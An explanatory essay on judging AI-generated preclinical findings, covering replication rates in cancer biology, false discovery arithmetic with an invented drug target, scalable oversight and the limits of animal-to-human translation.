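# How far to trust AI-generated scientific findings, given how often preclinical research replicates

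## What does it mean to accept an AI-generated finding?

In preclinical research, biomedical researchers look for treatments by testing hypotheses about disease in cells and animals before any patient takes part. Some of these hypotheses now come from AI scientist systems, software built on AI models that may also plan experiments, analyse data and write up results. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several of these systems, according to Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, though evidence for the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. It is hard to judge how much to believe such findings, partly because only about half or fewer of the retested preclinical cancer effects published by human scientists have held up.

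An overseer is a person or body that decides whether a finding may be relied on. In an invented example, an AI scientist system gives a cancer laboratory the finding that a protein, KX7, keeps pancreatic tumours growing and that a drug blocking it would slow them. KX7 would then be a drug target, meaning a molecule that a drug acts on. The head of the laboratory decides whether to test the idea, a funder decides whether to pay for further work that builds on it, and a journal editor decides whether to publish it. If the work gets far enough, a company and a regulator decide whether to start a trial in patients. The AI system's developer also decides whether to present KX7 to customers as a discovery.

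"Accept" means something different in each of these decisions because a mistake does a different amount of harm. A one-in-ten chance of being right may justify a cheap experiment on cells, but it wouldn't justify dosing patients. Wrongly rejecting a finding can also do harm. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, borrow an example from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in which a false alarm on a tuberculosis X-ray causes worry until the next test, while a missed case goes untreated and infects others. A real drug target that a laboratory wrongly discards can stay lost for a long time, especially in poorly funded areas such as childhood cancers, where another team is unlikely to find it. Kane and Kimmelman also report that companies and researchers typically decide to start a trial based on a handful of papers, some safety data and related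 trials, and considerations such as commercial potential, so experts can accept a target that isn't real.

### Five kinds of claim

The KX7 finding could reach an overseer in any of five forms.

1. An untested hypothesis: blocking KX7 would slow pancreatic tumours. Only the published literature and the model's reasoning support it.
2. An analysis of existing data: in a public set of patient records, people whose tumours contained more KX7 died sooner.
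3. One laboratory result: in one laboratory, tumour cells treated with a KX7-blocking compound grew more slowly than untreated cells.
4. An independently replicated result: a second laboratory, with its own cells and its own supply of the compound, saw the same slowing.
5. A clinical claim: patients with pancreatic cancer live longer if they take the compound.

Even an untested hypothesis has to meet a standard. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) defines a hypothesis as a testable and falsifiable statement about how two or more variables relate. "KX7 plays a role in cancer" would hardly qualify, since almost any observation fits it.

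Analyses of existing data are easy to mistake for experiments because they come with numbers and charts. In one real case, *When AI Does Science* (2025) used cellular and clinical datasets to check three radiation biology hypotheses generated by the AI scientist system Kosmos. It tested them against null models, which show what the data would look like if there were nothing to find. Such checks can expose a pattern that chance would produce anyway, but they cannot show what happens when somebody intervenes. People with more KX7 in their tumours might die sooner because fast-growing tumours make more of the protein, in which case blocking it would do nothing for them.

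Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, uses "claim drift" for the slide from a claim that the evidence supports to a stronger one that it does not. Li's remedy is to state what the evidence supports together with what it does not. For AI systems that propose drug hypotheses, this means stating that selected laboratory tests support a candidate under the conditions of those tests, and that nobody has yet validated a therapy or established a general mechanism.

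Drift can also happen inside a single report. Suppose the AI system writes that blocking KX7 slowed the cells' growth *because* KX7 controls their iron supply, but the experiment measured only growth. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI scientist systems, that the best-checked part of an output lends credibility to the accompanying interpretation. They recommend asking separately how each claim was checked. An overseer could then reasonably accept the slowed growth and leave the iron explanation in the first category, as an untested hypothesis.

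### Reproduction, replication and translation

Reproducing a result means rerunning the analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the same numbers. Replicating it means repeating the study with new data to see whether the result appears again. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses the same distinction but warns that disciplines use the two words in contradictory ways. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery defined them the other way round, so anyone reading both AI and biology papers should check which definitions each paper uses. Translation means turning a laboratory finding into a treatment that works in people.

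A finding can pass any of these checks and fail the next. Suppose the analysis of patient records reproduces, so that everyone who runs the code gets the same gap in survival. One hospital may still have supplied most of the sickest patients and also measured KX7 with a kit that reads too high. Rerunning the code would repeat that error, but testing the finding in new patients from other hospitals would expose it.

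Suppose the cell experiment replicates in a second laboratory. The effect could be real and still not benefit any patient. Both laboratories might have used the same line of cells, one that happens to depend on KX7 far more than most tumours do, or the dose that slows the cells might poison a patient's liver. Kane and Kimmelman point out that cancer biology is more exposed to this problem than psychology or economics. Psychologists usually study people directly, whereas cancer biologists study cells and mice and need extra assumptions to draw conclusions about people.

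Failing a check does not always mean a finding is false, either. If a laboratory loses its raw data, nobody can reproduce its analysis, but the effect may still be real. The National Academies attribute some failed replications to mistakes, bias or fraud, and others to an unnoticed source of variation, which can be worth knowing about. They also treat replication as a matter of degree, based on how closely two studies agree given the uncertainty in each.

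### What one positive result is worth

How far a single positive experiment should move an overseer's belief in KX7 depends on what else the AI system has proposed. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through an example with 1,000 tests of candidate drugs that applies directly to drug targets. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 targets, including KX7, and 100 are true in the limited sense that blocking the target really does slow tumour cells in the experiment that tests it. A laboratory tests all 1,000.

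| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis true | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Hypothesis false | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. At 80% power, the experiments find 80 of the 100 real effects and miss 20. The *false-positive rate* is the share of false hypotheses that test positive anyway. The laboratory follows the usual convention of counting a result as positive when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so the rate here is 5%, and 45 of the 900 false hypotheses test positive. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect.

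The laboratory ends up with 125 positive results, of which 80 are correct. The *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are true, is 80/125, or 64%. The *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false results among those declared positive, is 45/125 here, or 36%. The 5% in the table is the share of the 900 false hypotheses that test positive, but many people read "p = 0.05" as a 5% chance that a positive result is wrong. An overseer looking at a positive result for KX7 needs the share of the 125 positives that are false, which is 36%.

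The *likelihood ratio* packs the strength of the evidence into one number: how many times more probable a result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a positive result here it is 0.80/0.05, which is 16. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives the rule for using it:

odds after the study = odds before the study × likelihood ratio

Before the experiment, the odds on KX7 were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The positive result raises them to 16 to 9, which is again a probability of 64% (16/25). The likelihood ratio is therefore 16, and by a common convention that Kane and Kimmelman cite, a ratio above 10 counts as strong evidence. More than a third of the positives are still false, because false hypotheses outnumbered true ones 9 to 1 at the start.

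The weak point in this reasoning is the base rate, the fraction of tested hypotheses that are true. A laboratory chooses its significance threshold and can estimate its power, but Colquhoun concedes that one has to guess the base rate. If homeopathic pills are identical to the placebo, the base rate for trials of them is zero and every positive result is a false positive, however well the researchers ran the trial. Kane and Kimmelman expect a very low base rate in Alzheimer's disease, where good hypotheses are scarce, and a higher one in haemophilia, whose causes biologists understand well. The base rate for an AI system's hypotheses also remains a guess until someone tests a fair sample of them, including ones its developers would not have chosen to display.

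The table also assumes good laboratory practice, with proper randomisation and a single outcome chosen in advance, and Colquhoun says that real experiments can only do worse. The general argument goes back to *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which also says that small studies, flexible analysis and financial interest all make a positive finding less likely to be true. Statisticians who correct for testing many outcomes at once also use the term "false discovery rate", with the same definition but in a different setting. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, Colquhoun (2015) admitted that choosing the term may have been a mistake.

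Independent replication removes most of the false positives. By the same arithmetic, if the 125 positives go through a second experiment of the same quality, about 64 of the 80 true targets pass again but only about 2 of the 45 false ones, so roughly 97% of the targets that pass twice are real. The second round also rejects some real targets, and by the end the laboratory has dropped 36 of its original 100. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, derived the general result for any number of studies. They cautioned that the positive predictive value stays low when the studies that agree are underpowered, and that replication helps much less if researchers report only their successes.

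"True" in the table means true of cells in a dish, so these percentages don't apply to the clinical claim. The share of targets that would help patients is smaller.

### Why biology is a hard case for oversight

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult to check directly. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focus on difficulty and define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human overseers well before experts become unable to understand it. Most of the proposed methods use AI to help supervise AI. In debate, a model argues both sides of a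 question before a human judge, and in self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the common aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

Bowman and colleagues got encouraging results from a very simple method. They gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable AI assistant to talk to. The pairs scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than unaided people. But the researchers could score the answers because an answer key already existed. There is no answer key for KX7, so two AI models could debate the target at length and the judge would still not know whether blocking it slows tumours.

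Mathematicians are better off than preclinical researchers because they can give an AI-written proof they doubt to a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from the assumptions. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, many with proofs in Lean. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, call the release the largest demonstration so far that a machine can check claims no human has checked by hand.

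The same three chemists tried to extend the method to natural science, and their attempt shows its limits. AI agents answered four small problems, such as estimating the fish population of a lake or the time a cup of coffee takes to cool, and backed each answer with a Lean proof. A human reviewer read only the assumptions and conclusions, never more than 97 lines, while Lean checked full proofs of up to 428 lines. But checking the assumptions still required someone who knew something about lakes and coffee. Medvedev and colleagues explain that a scientific theory generalises from observations, and no amount of data can formally prove it without a further assumption, such as a probability model. Cornelio and colleagues similarly point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms. For KX7, Lean could confirm that 64% follows from a base rate of 10%, a power of 80% and a false-positive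 rate of 5%, but it could not detect that the flask contained the wrong cells.

Proof checking also has a weakness, since a formal statement may not capture what the mathematician meant, and Lean cannot check whether it does. Ding and colleagues still put proof assistants at the top of their eight-step ranking of checks. Tests that a computer can execute come second, physical experiments and simulators third, expert judgment sixth, and an AI model's opinion of its own work last.

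An experiment on KX7 is therefore a good check by the standards of most AI-assisted research, because the cells' growth does not depend on how confident or well written the AI's report was. But Fang and colleagues note that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas in mathematics a computer can often verify a candidate solution at negligible cost as soon as a model generates it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 paper, concludes that AI may therefore speed up formal fields such as mathematics first, and other fields according to how well they can overcome their bottlenecks in validating results. An AI system can propose another thousand targets while a laboratory that is already short of capacity is still growing the cells for KX7.

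## How often do preclinical cancer findings replicate?

A laboratory head deciding how far to trust a first positive result on KX7 can look at how often similar published results held up when other scientists repeated the experiments. Drug companies have a strong reason to repeat them, since they take many of their targets from the academic literature and lose money on the ones that turn out to be wrong. Two companies published their success rates, and both rates were low.

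### The Bayer and Amgen reports

In 2011, a team at Bayer HealthCare reported that only about 25% of the published preclinical studies it checked held up well enough for the company's projects to continue. About 70% of the studies it checked were cancer research. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reports that cancer scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen, including Begley, spent about a decade trying to confirm 53 "landmark" papers before building on them. They succeeded with 6 (11%).

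When a finding failed, Amgen's scientists tried to contact the original authors, exchange reagents (the antibodies, chemicals and other supplies an experiment uses) and repeat the work under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory. This gave findings a better chance of replicating, but other choices made failure more likely. Amgen deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, and it expected some of them to fail. Its scientists also tested the findings in additional models, because a drug programme needs an effect that holds beyond the one cell line or mouse strain in the paper. So a finding could fail at Amgen even if the original experiment would have worked again exactly as described.

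Nobody outside the company can tell how often that happened. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) point out that both firms, for commercial reasons, released very little about which studies had failed to replicate, how they had repeated them or what obstacles they had met. Begley and Ellis say the two reports may also share some papers, which would mean they are not fully independent evidence.

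Begley and Ellis report that when Amgen could confirm a finding, the original researchers had paid close attention to controls, reagents and their own possible bias, and had described all their data. For the findings it could not confirm, the people analysing the data often knew which samples had received the treatment, and they frequently published a single experiment, sometimes one chosen because it fitted the hypothesis. This difference is plausible, but readers cannot check it without a list of the papers. Nor can they check the most worrying detail in the report, that some of the unconfirmed papers had led to hundreds of follow-up publications, and even to clinical trials, without anyone testing the original claim.

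### The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology

A larger project, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, openly repeated cancer experiments from 2013 to 2020. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit, ran it with Science Exchange, a marketplace where scientists hire outside laboratories. Despite its name, the project tested replication, because the laboratories collected new data.

The team selected the most cited and most widely read cancer biology papers from each year from 2010 to 2012. It excluded clinical trials, papers based entirely on genomics or other high-throughput work, and papers that needed samples or equipment it was unlikely to obtain. The final sample had 53 papers, 50 of them from the *Nature*, *Cell* and *Science* families of journals. The team picked 193 experiments from the 53 papers, favouring those that supported each paper's main conclusions.

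For each paper, the team then wrote a Registered Report, a full protocol and analysis plan that a journal reviews before any data exist. *eLife* sent the plans to outside experts for review and invited the original authors to take part. Once it had accepted a plan, it would not reject the finished study because of a negative result. Every experiment needed at least 80% power to detect an effect as large as the original one, and the laboratories that ran the experiments had no stake in the results.

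The team completed 50 of the 193 experiments, from 23 of the 53 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why the team did not complete the other 143.

The papers did not describe any of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the team to design a protocol without asking the authors questions. They typically left out details such as the catalogue number of a reagent, the number of cells injected into each mouse, or the day the tumours were measured. To choose a sample size, the team also needed to know how large and how variable the original effect was, but data were publicly accessible for only 4 experiments, and for 131 (68%) the team got no data even after asking. For about a quarter of the experiments, the paper showed only a representative image.

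The original authors were extremely or very helpful for 41% of the experiments, and unhelpful or silent for 32%. The amount of help the replication team asked for explained little of this difference. Some authors tracked down former colleagues who had moved to other institutions, while another answered a request for details with "a standard procedure was used". Even willing authors could not always provide what the team needed. A legal agreement to transfer one plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry a gene into cells, was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team made the plasmid itself.

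As costs rose, the team abandoned some workable experiments to finish others that were further along. It submitted protocols for 97 experiments, *eLife* accepted 87, and laboratories started 76. Two-thirds of these needed changes after work began, and the laboratories could make the changes in full for only 41% of the experiments that needed them. One experiment that was never completed, on the brain cancer glioblastoma, required at least 80% of the cells to carry an added gene before the test could begin. The laboratory tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions but never reached 80%, so it stopped without testing the claim that killing blood-vessel cells derived from the tumour makes the tumour shrink.

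Each replication took an average of 197 weeks, nearly four years, from selecting the paper to publishing the results, and each experiment cost about $53,000. That is much less than the cost of a clinical trial of a drug that doesn't work, but replication is still far too slow and expensive to apply to every target an AI scientist system can propose.

### Seven ways to compare two results

The 50 experiments produced 158 effects, because a single experiment might measure both tumour size and how long the mice survived. The original authors had interpreted 136 of these as positive, meaning the treatment did something, and 22 as null, meaning it made no meaningful difference.

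The original experiment and its repeat both give uncertain measurements, and there is no agreed way to judge whether two uncertain measurements match. Errington and colleagues therefore used seven criteria to judge whether an effect had replicated. For positive effects with numerical data, the success rate ranged from 3% to 79%, depending on the criterion.

| Criterion | Replications that met it |
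|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 80 of 101 (79%) |
| Same direction and statistically significant | 42 of 97 (43%) |
| Original effect inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 17 of 97 (18%) |
| Replication effect inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 42 of 97 (43%) |
| Replication effect inside the original's 95% prediction interval | 56 of 97 (58%) |
| Significant when both sets of data are combined | 60 of 97 (62%) |
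| Effect at least as large as the original | 3 of 97 (3%) |

A confidence interval is roughly the range of effect sizes that fit a study's data, and it is wide when the study is small. A prediction interval is the range in which a new study's result should fall. It is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for chance in both studies. The team put tumour weights, survival times and cell counts on a common scale using the *standardised effect size*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of values within them.

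These invented results for KX7 show how a finding can meet some criteria and fail others. The first laboratory finds a standardised effect size of 3.0, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 5.5. A second laboratory runs a larger experiment and finds 0.8, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.5. Both effects point the same way, the second is significant, 0.8 lies inside the first laboratory's confidence and prediction intervals, and the combined data are significant. But 3.0 is far outside the second laboratory's confidence interval, and the second effect is nearly three-quarters smaller than the first. KX7 meets five of the seven criteria, yet a company that had planned its drug around the original figure would still be badly misled.

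Each criterion also tends to make replication look either more or less successful. Matching direction is easy, since pure noise would do it half the time. Significance depends on the power of the replication, so Errington and colleagues calculated that about 87% of the replications should have been significant in the same direction if the original results had been accurate. The actual figure was 43%, with a confidence interval of 25% to 62%. That interval is wide because many of the effects came from the same few papers. Another 7 of the 97 replications were significant in the opposite direction.

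The gap between 18% and 43% in the two confidence-interval rows comes mostly from sample size. The replications were usually larger, so their intervals were narrower and more likely to exclude the original effect. When the original study is small and imprecise, its interval is so wide that almost any later result will fall inside it. Combining the data also favours the original, because any bias from publishing only the best experiment carries over into the combined estimate.

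To judge replication overall, the team used the five criteria that work for both positive and null effects, which excluded direction and relative size. They counted an effect as replicated if it met at least three of the five. By this rule, 40% of positive effects (39 of 97) and 80% of null effects (12 of 15) replicated, for a combined rate of 46%.

The usually quoted success rate of 40% depends a good deal on the rule for counting a replication as a success. Of the 97 positive effects, 13 passed all five criteria, 63 passed some, and 21 passed none. The success rate is therefore 13% if a replication must pass all five criteria and 78% if it only has to pass one. But no reasonable rule brings the rate close to what we would expect if the original results were accurate.

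The 80% success rate for null effects deserves less weight than it seems to. There were only 15 such effects, and finding no significant difference counts towards success, though noise alone can easily produce that result. When the team combined the original and replication data, 5 of the 15 effects became significant. Errington and colleagues give toxicity as a case where this matters, because a small study that finds no harm may have been too small to detect it.

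### Smaller effects, above all in animals

The original papers and the replications differed most consistently in effect size. The median standardised effect size for positive effects was 2.96 in the original experiments and 0.43 in the replications, a drop of 85%. The effect was smaller in the replication in 94 of 97 cases, compared with the roughly half that would be expected if the original results were accurate.

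Small samples and a significance threshold can produce much of this overstatement without any dishonesty. The median sample size behind the original positive effects was eight. With four mice in each of two groups, the observed effect has to be about 1.7 standard deviations to reach p = 0.05. If the true effect is 1.0, every experiment that reaches significance overstates it by at least 70%, and experiments that come closer to the true effect miss significance and tend to go unpublished. Selective reporting and flexible analysis inflate published effects further.

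Larger original effects tended to go with larger replication effects (a rank correlation of 0.47), and 79% of replication effects matched the original in direction, well above the 50% expected by chance. Many of the papers seem to have found real effects but exaggerated their size. An AI scientist system that learns from such papers will take in the exaggerated figures along with the real effects.

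Only 3 of 25 positive effects from animal experiments (12%) were significant in the same direction on replication, against 39 of 72 (54%) from experiments in cells and other non-animal systems. Errington and colleagues attribute this gap to the smaller size of the original animal effects (a median of 1.61, against 3.65) rather than to animal work being less reliable. Effects shrank by about the same proportion in both groups, 84% in animals and 78% elsewhere, which left the animal effects much harder to tell apart from zero. In a statistical model that considered several possible influences together, the size of the original effect was a better predictor of success than whether the experiment used animals, which had no consistent association with it.

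This explanation is uncertain because it rests on only 25 animal effects, but which reading is right may not matter much in practice. Companies often start clinical trials based on animal results, and those results had a median effect of 0.25 when repeated. The original papers also rarely mentioned basic protections against bias. Of the 15 animal experiments that the team repeated, one reported assigning animals to groups at random. None reported choosing the sample size in advance or blinding, which means keeping the experimenters unaware of which animals had received the treatment. With so few reports, the team could not test whether these protections make a finding more likely to replicate.

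### The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative

Famous cancer papers may not be typical of biomedical research. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative instead selected experiments at random from articles across the life sciences, published by mainly Brazilian teams between 1998 and 2017. It included only experiments that used one of three common methods: the MTT assay, a colour test often used to estimate how many cells are alive; RT-PCR, which measures gene activity; and the elevated plus maze, which tests anxiety in rodents.

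The coordinators planned to have three laboratories repeat each of 60 experiments, for a total of 180 replications. The laboratories did not know the original result or who had obtained it. They also got no help from the original authors, because the coordinators wanted to know how often a laboratory could repeat a finding from the published article alone, as they explain in *Reproducibility*, an eLife interview with the team. The project cost about $208,000, or roughly $1,500 for each replication delivered. To keep costs down, the coordinators excluded any experiment that would cost more than about $1,300 to repeat.

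Fifty-six laboratories delivered 143 replications. A committee that could not see the results then checked whether each one was a valid test. It rejected 53 because the laboratories had departed too far from the protocol, used too few samples, kept poor records or counted samples as independent when they were not. That left 90 valid replications of 45 experiments.

Success rates ranged from 20% to 44% across five criteria. The pooled replications were significant in the original direction for 9 of the 45 experiments (20%), and the pooled estimate fell inside the original confidence interval for 13 (29%). For 10 experiments (22%), at least half of the individual replications were significant. Of the 39 experiments with more than one replication, 17 (44%) had an original effect within the range predicted from the replications. In 19 of the 45 experiments (42%), at least half of the laboratories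 involved judged that they had replicated the result, often on loose grounds such as an effect in the same direction.

Effects were also smaller in the Brazilian replications. The median difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original articles and 8% in the replications.

These figures are fairly robust to changes in the analysis. Including the rejected replications barely changed them. Across every combination of criteria, samples and statistical methods the coordinators considered, the median success rate was 25%, and half the combinations gave a rate between 19% and 33%. But with only 45 experiments, the estimate is imprecise. Nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 34%, by the confidence-interval method one reviewer suggested in comments eLife published with the study.

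An earlier preprint of the study gives slightly different rates. After it appeared, the coordinators found mistakes in how they had compiled the results and corrected the data for 26 replications, 18% of the total.

### Were the replications at fault?

Some scientists doubted the cancer project's method from the start. *The challenges of replication* (2017), an *eLife* editorial published when the first five replication studies appeared, set out several worries, including that contract laboratories might lack the original teams' skill or motivation. This matters most when researchers grow tumours in mice, because the results vary a lot and depend on the researcher's experience.

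The project's data give this explanation little support. Replication success had no consistent link with the use of a contract laboratory, whether the original authors had shared materials, or how well they had answered questions. This is a weak test because the effects came from only 23 papers, and Errington and colleagues don't claim that these factors never matter. But Amgen's results also weaken the explanation, since its scientists failed to confirm 47 of 53 papers even though they could get guidance from the original authors.

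A second worry in the editorial was that the team could try each experiment only once. In two of the first five studies, the control tumours, which received no treatment, grew too fast or too slowly or shrank by themselves, so nobody could tell whether the treatment worked. An ordinary academic laboratory would have changed the number of injected cells and tried again. The fixed protocol generally ruled that out, because it was designed to stop researchers from adjusting an experiment until they got the result they wanted.

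The Brazilian coordinators, whose laboratories ran into the same problem, think that trying once with a fixed protocol will probably underestimate how many findings can be repeated, while adjusting the experiment until the result appears will probably overestimate it. Amgen's approach was closer to repeated adjustment and still confirmed only 11% of the papers it tested, although it had chosen them for their novelty.

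The editorial also warned that if three experiments from a sound paper are repeated with 80% power, there is only about a 50% chance that all three will reach significance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). So it would be wrong to condemn a paper because one of its experiments failed to replicate. This objection applies less to the overall rate, because the expected figure of 87% already allows for such misses.

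It does not allow for original effects that were inflated. The team chose sample sizes that would detect an effect as large as the published one, so a replication could easily miss a smaller true effect. Four mice per group give about 93% power when the true effect is 3.0 but only about 22% when it is 1.0. Some of the failed replications could therefore have missed real effects that were smaller than published. Errington and colleagues checked for this using the p-values of the non-significant replications. If many had narrowly missed significance, their p-values would have clustered just above 0.05. Instead the values were spread out, and the team could not statistically distinguish them from the values expected if none of those effects existed. This test cannot rule out a fair number of missed effects, but it doesn't suggest that most of the replications failed narrowly.

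Low power was a more obvious problem in Brazil, where measurements varied much more within the replications than they had in the original articles. The coordinators looked separately at 35 experiments in which the replications together had at least 80% power to detect the original difference. Of these, 26% showed a significant effect in the original direction, compared with 20% overall. Low power explains some but not most of the failures there.

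#### Different laboratories, different results

Another defence of the original papers is that the original result and a conflicting replication could both be right. Cells, reagents, mice and even the time of year differ between laboratories, and an effect might depend on one of them. The Brazilian study provides better evidence on this than the cancer project, because several laboratories repeated the same experiment. Their results often differed considerably, even though none of them knew what the original had found or had any obvious reason to prefer one answer. In the eLife interview, the coordinators said this had somewhat surprised them. They had started out thinking about publication bias and flexible analysis, and came to think that the technical difficulty of the work was also part of the problem.

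But the original results differed from the replications by more than the replications differed from each other, typically by a factor of about 1.2. Ordinary variation between laboratories doesn't easily explain this extra gap, which is consistent with selective publication of striking results. The gap was clearest for the maze test and barely visible for the MTT assay.

Even if KX7's effect depends on context, that is a poor argument for funding work on it. If the compound slows tumour cells in one laboratory but not in another that followed the same instructions, there is little reason to expect it to work across patients, whose tumours vary far more than two batches of cells do.

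This defence is also easy to invent once the results are known. One of the cancer replications tested whether cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, were unusually sensitive to drugs called PARP inhibitors. The team could not get all of the original cell lines and proposed others from the same disease, and the reviewers of the protocol raised no concern. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers cited the different cell lines as a likely reason. They also criticised the timing of one experiment, although it matched the timing in the original. They may have been right about the cells, but only another experiment could show that. Errington and colleagues listed the cell lines as a possible explanation but refused to label the result "inconclusive".

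#### The choice of papers

The success rates also depend on which papers people chose to repeat. Highly cited papers might do worse than average, since surprising claims attract attention and are more often wrong, or better, since prestigious journals may examine them more closely. The 143 cancer experiments that nobody finished could also skew the results, though Errington and colleagues say they cannot tell in which direction. The completed experiments would make the field look better than it is if the laboratories with sound results also kept good records and replied to questions, or worse if the team happened to pick weaker experiments within each paper.

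The random Brazilian sample had a lower rate of significant replications than the cancer project (20% against 43%), which suggests that the fame of the original papers is not the main reason findings fail to replicate. The two projects differed in too many other ways to explain the gap between their rates. Replication rates have also been low elsewhere in preclinical research. Errington and colleagues cite a programme on spinal cord injury in which only 2 of 12 replications clearly repeated the original finding. They also cite an institute for the nerve disease ALS that tested more than 100 potential drugs in mice and saw no benefit from any of them, although earlier research had reported that they slowed the disease.

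The cancer papers in the project all date from 2010 to 2012. Many journals have since tightened their rules on reporting methods and sharing data, but nobody has repeated the project on comparable recent papers to see whether the new rules helped. Until someone does, "about half or fewer" is a fair estimate of how often published preclinical effects replicate, though the rate for a particular kind of experiment could be much higher or lower.

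### What a failed replication means

A replication rate describes a body of research, but an overseer usually has to decide about a single finding. Rodgers and Collings (2021), in *What have we learned?*, an editorial on the finished cancer project, stress that a replication does not prove the original finding right or wrong, whether it succeeds or fails. After years of work, Errington and colleagues say they have a definitive understanding of "precisely zero" of the findings they tested.

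How much a failed replication should count against a finding depends on what went wrong. Nosek and Errington (2017), in *Making sense of replications*, distinguish two cases. If the experimental model doesn't work as expected, for example because the control tumours grow at the wrong speed, the hypothesis hasn't been properly tested. The failure is then hardly evidence against it, though it may raise doubts about how the original team got the model to work. If the controls give the expected results but the treatment still shows no effect, that should lower belief in the finding, and by more if the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of useful size.

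A single failed replication rarely shows whether the original was wrong, the repeat was wrong, or an unnoticed difference between them mattered. It also doesn't invalidate the whole article. The Brazilian laboratories repeated the first significant comparison in each article, which was sometimes only a preliminary test or a low dose. A reviewer for eLife objected that a single experiment taken out of context does little to settle a dispute within a field.

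A successful replication doesn't show that the original explanation is right. The compound that blocks KX7 might also damage an unrelated protein, and that damage might be what slows the cells. Every laboratory that follows the same protocol would then see the cells slow down and wrongly credit KX7. Nosek and Errington call this kind of repeat a direct replication, and contrast it with a conceptual replication, which tests the same hypothesis by a different method, such as deleting the KX7 gene instead of using the compound. If the cells grew at their normal speed without the gene, the direct replications would still be evidence that the compound slows them, but the company would have the wrong target.

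## How often do laboratory findings lead to an approved treatment?

Even if blocking KX7 and deleting the gene both slow tumours in mice every time, a trial in patients would be a new test. In *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, Huang, Pawel and colleagues (2026) class a human trial as a conceptual replication of the animal work, because the subjects differ and the design often does too. Their example covers 15 animal studies and 6 human studies of amino acid supplements in pregnancy. The supplements lowered blood pressure by about 24 mmHg in the animals and about 4 mmHg in the women.

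### Why a sound result in mice can fail in people

Mice resemble patients only in some respects. Sueur (2026) points out in *The 5% Problem* that laboratory rodents seldom develop tumours spontaneously and that immunodeficient mice lack a working immune system. If KX7 mainly helps a tumour evade immune cells, an experiment in immunodeficient mice would miss that effect. Sueur also cites four kinds of stomach cancer drug that worked in animal models but failed to improve outcomes for patients.

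Patients may not tolerate the dose that works in mice, and the timing of treatment can differ. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, a large review of animal research by Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), reports that in cardiac arrest research, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped, while patients received them after about 19.4 minutes. The way a drug is given also matters. *A Systematic Review Comparing Experimental Design of Animal and Human Methotrexate Efficacy Studies* warns against assuming that a drug injected into young, healthy animals will work as a tablet in older people with several illnesses.

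Patients also vary more than laboratory animals do. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, though the typical stroke patient is elderly and has other diseases. Some harms cannot show up in animals. The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab worked in both animals and people, but a severe side effect did not appear in the animal studies because rodents do not carry the virus that causes it.

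A drug can also work and still never reach patients. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, names poor market prospects as a leading reason companies drop a drug. Competition is especially heavy in cancer, where many companies are developing similar products, so a company might abandon a KX7 drug because a rival is two years ahead.

Most failures in clinical trials still seem to have biological causes. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, attribute 77% of failures to causes such as harm to patients, lack of benefit or the way the body handles the drug. Several of them work for groups that oppose animal experiments, and one works for Emulate, which makes organ chips, an alternative to animals. But they may understate the biological share, because they counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological.

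### From the first animal study to approval

Ineichen and colleagues found 122 systematic reviews of whether treatments had carried over from animals to people. The reviews covered 54 diseases and 367 treatments, and the team looked up how far each treatment had progressed towards approval. To allow time for development, they based their main figures on the 281 treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old. Of these, 50% had reached a human study, 40% had reached a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and 5% had been approved. For the approved treatments, the median time from first animal study to approval was ten years.

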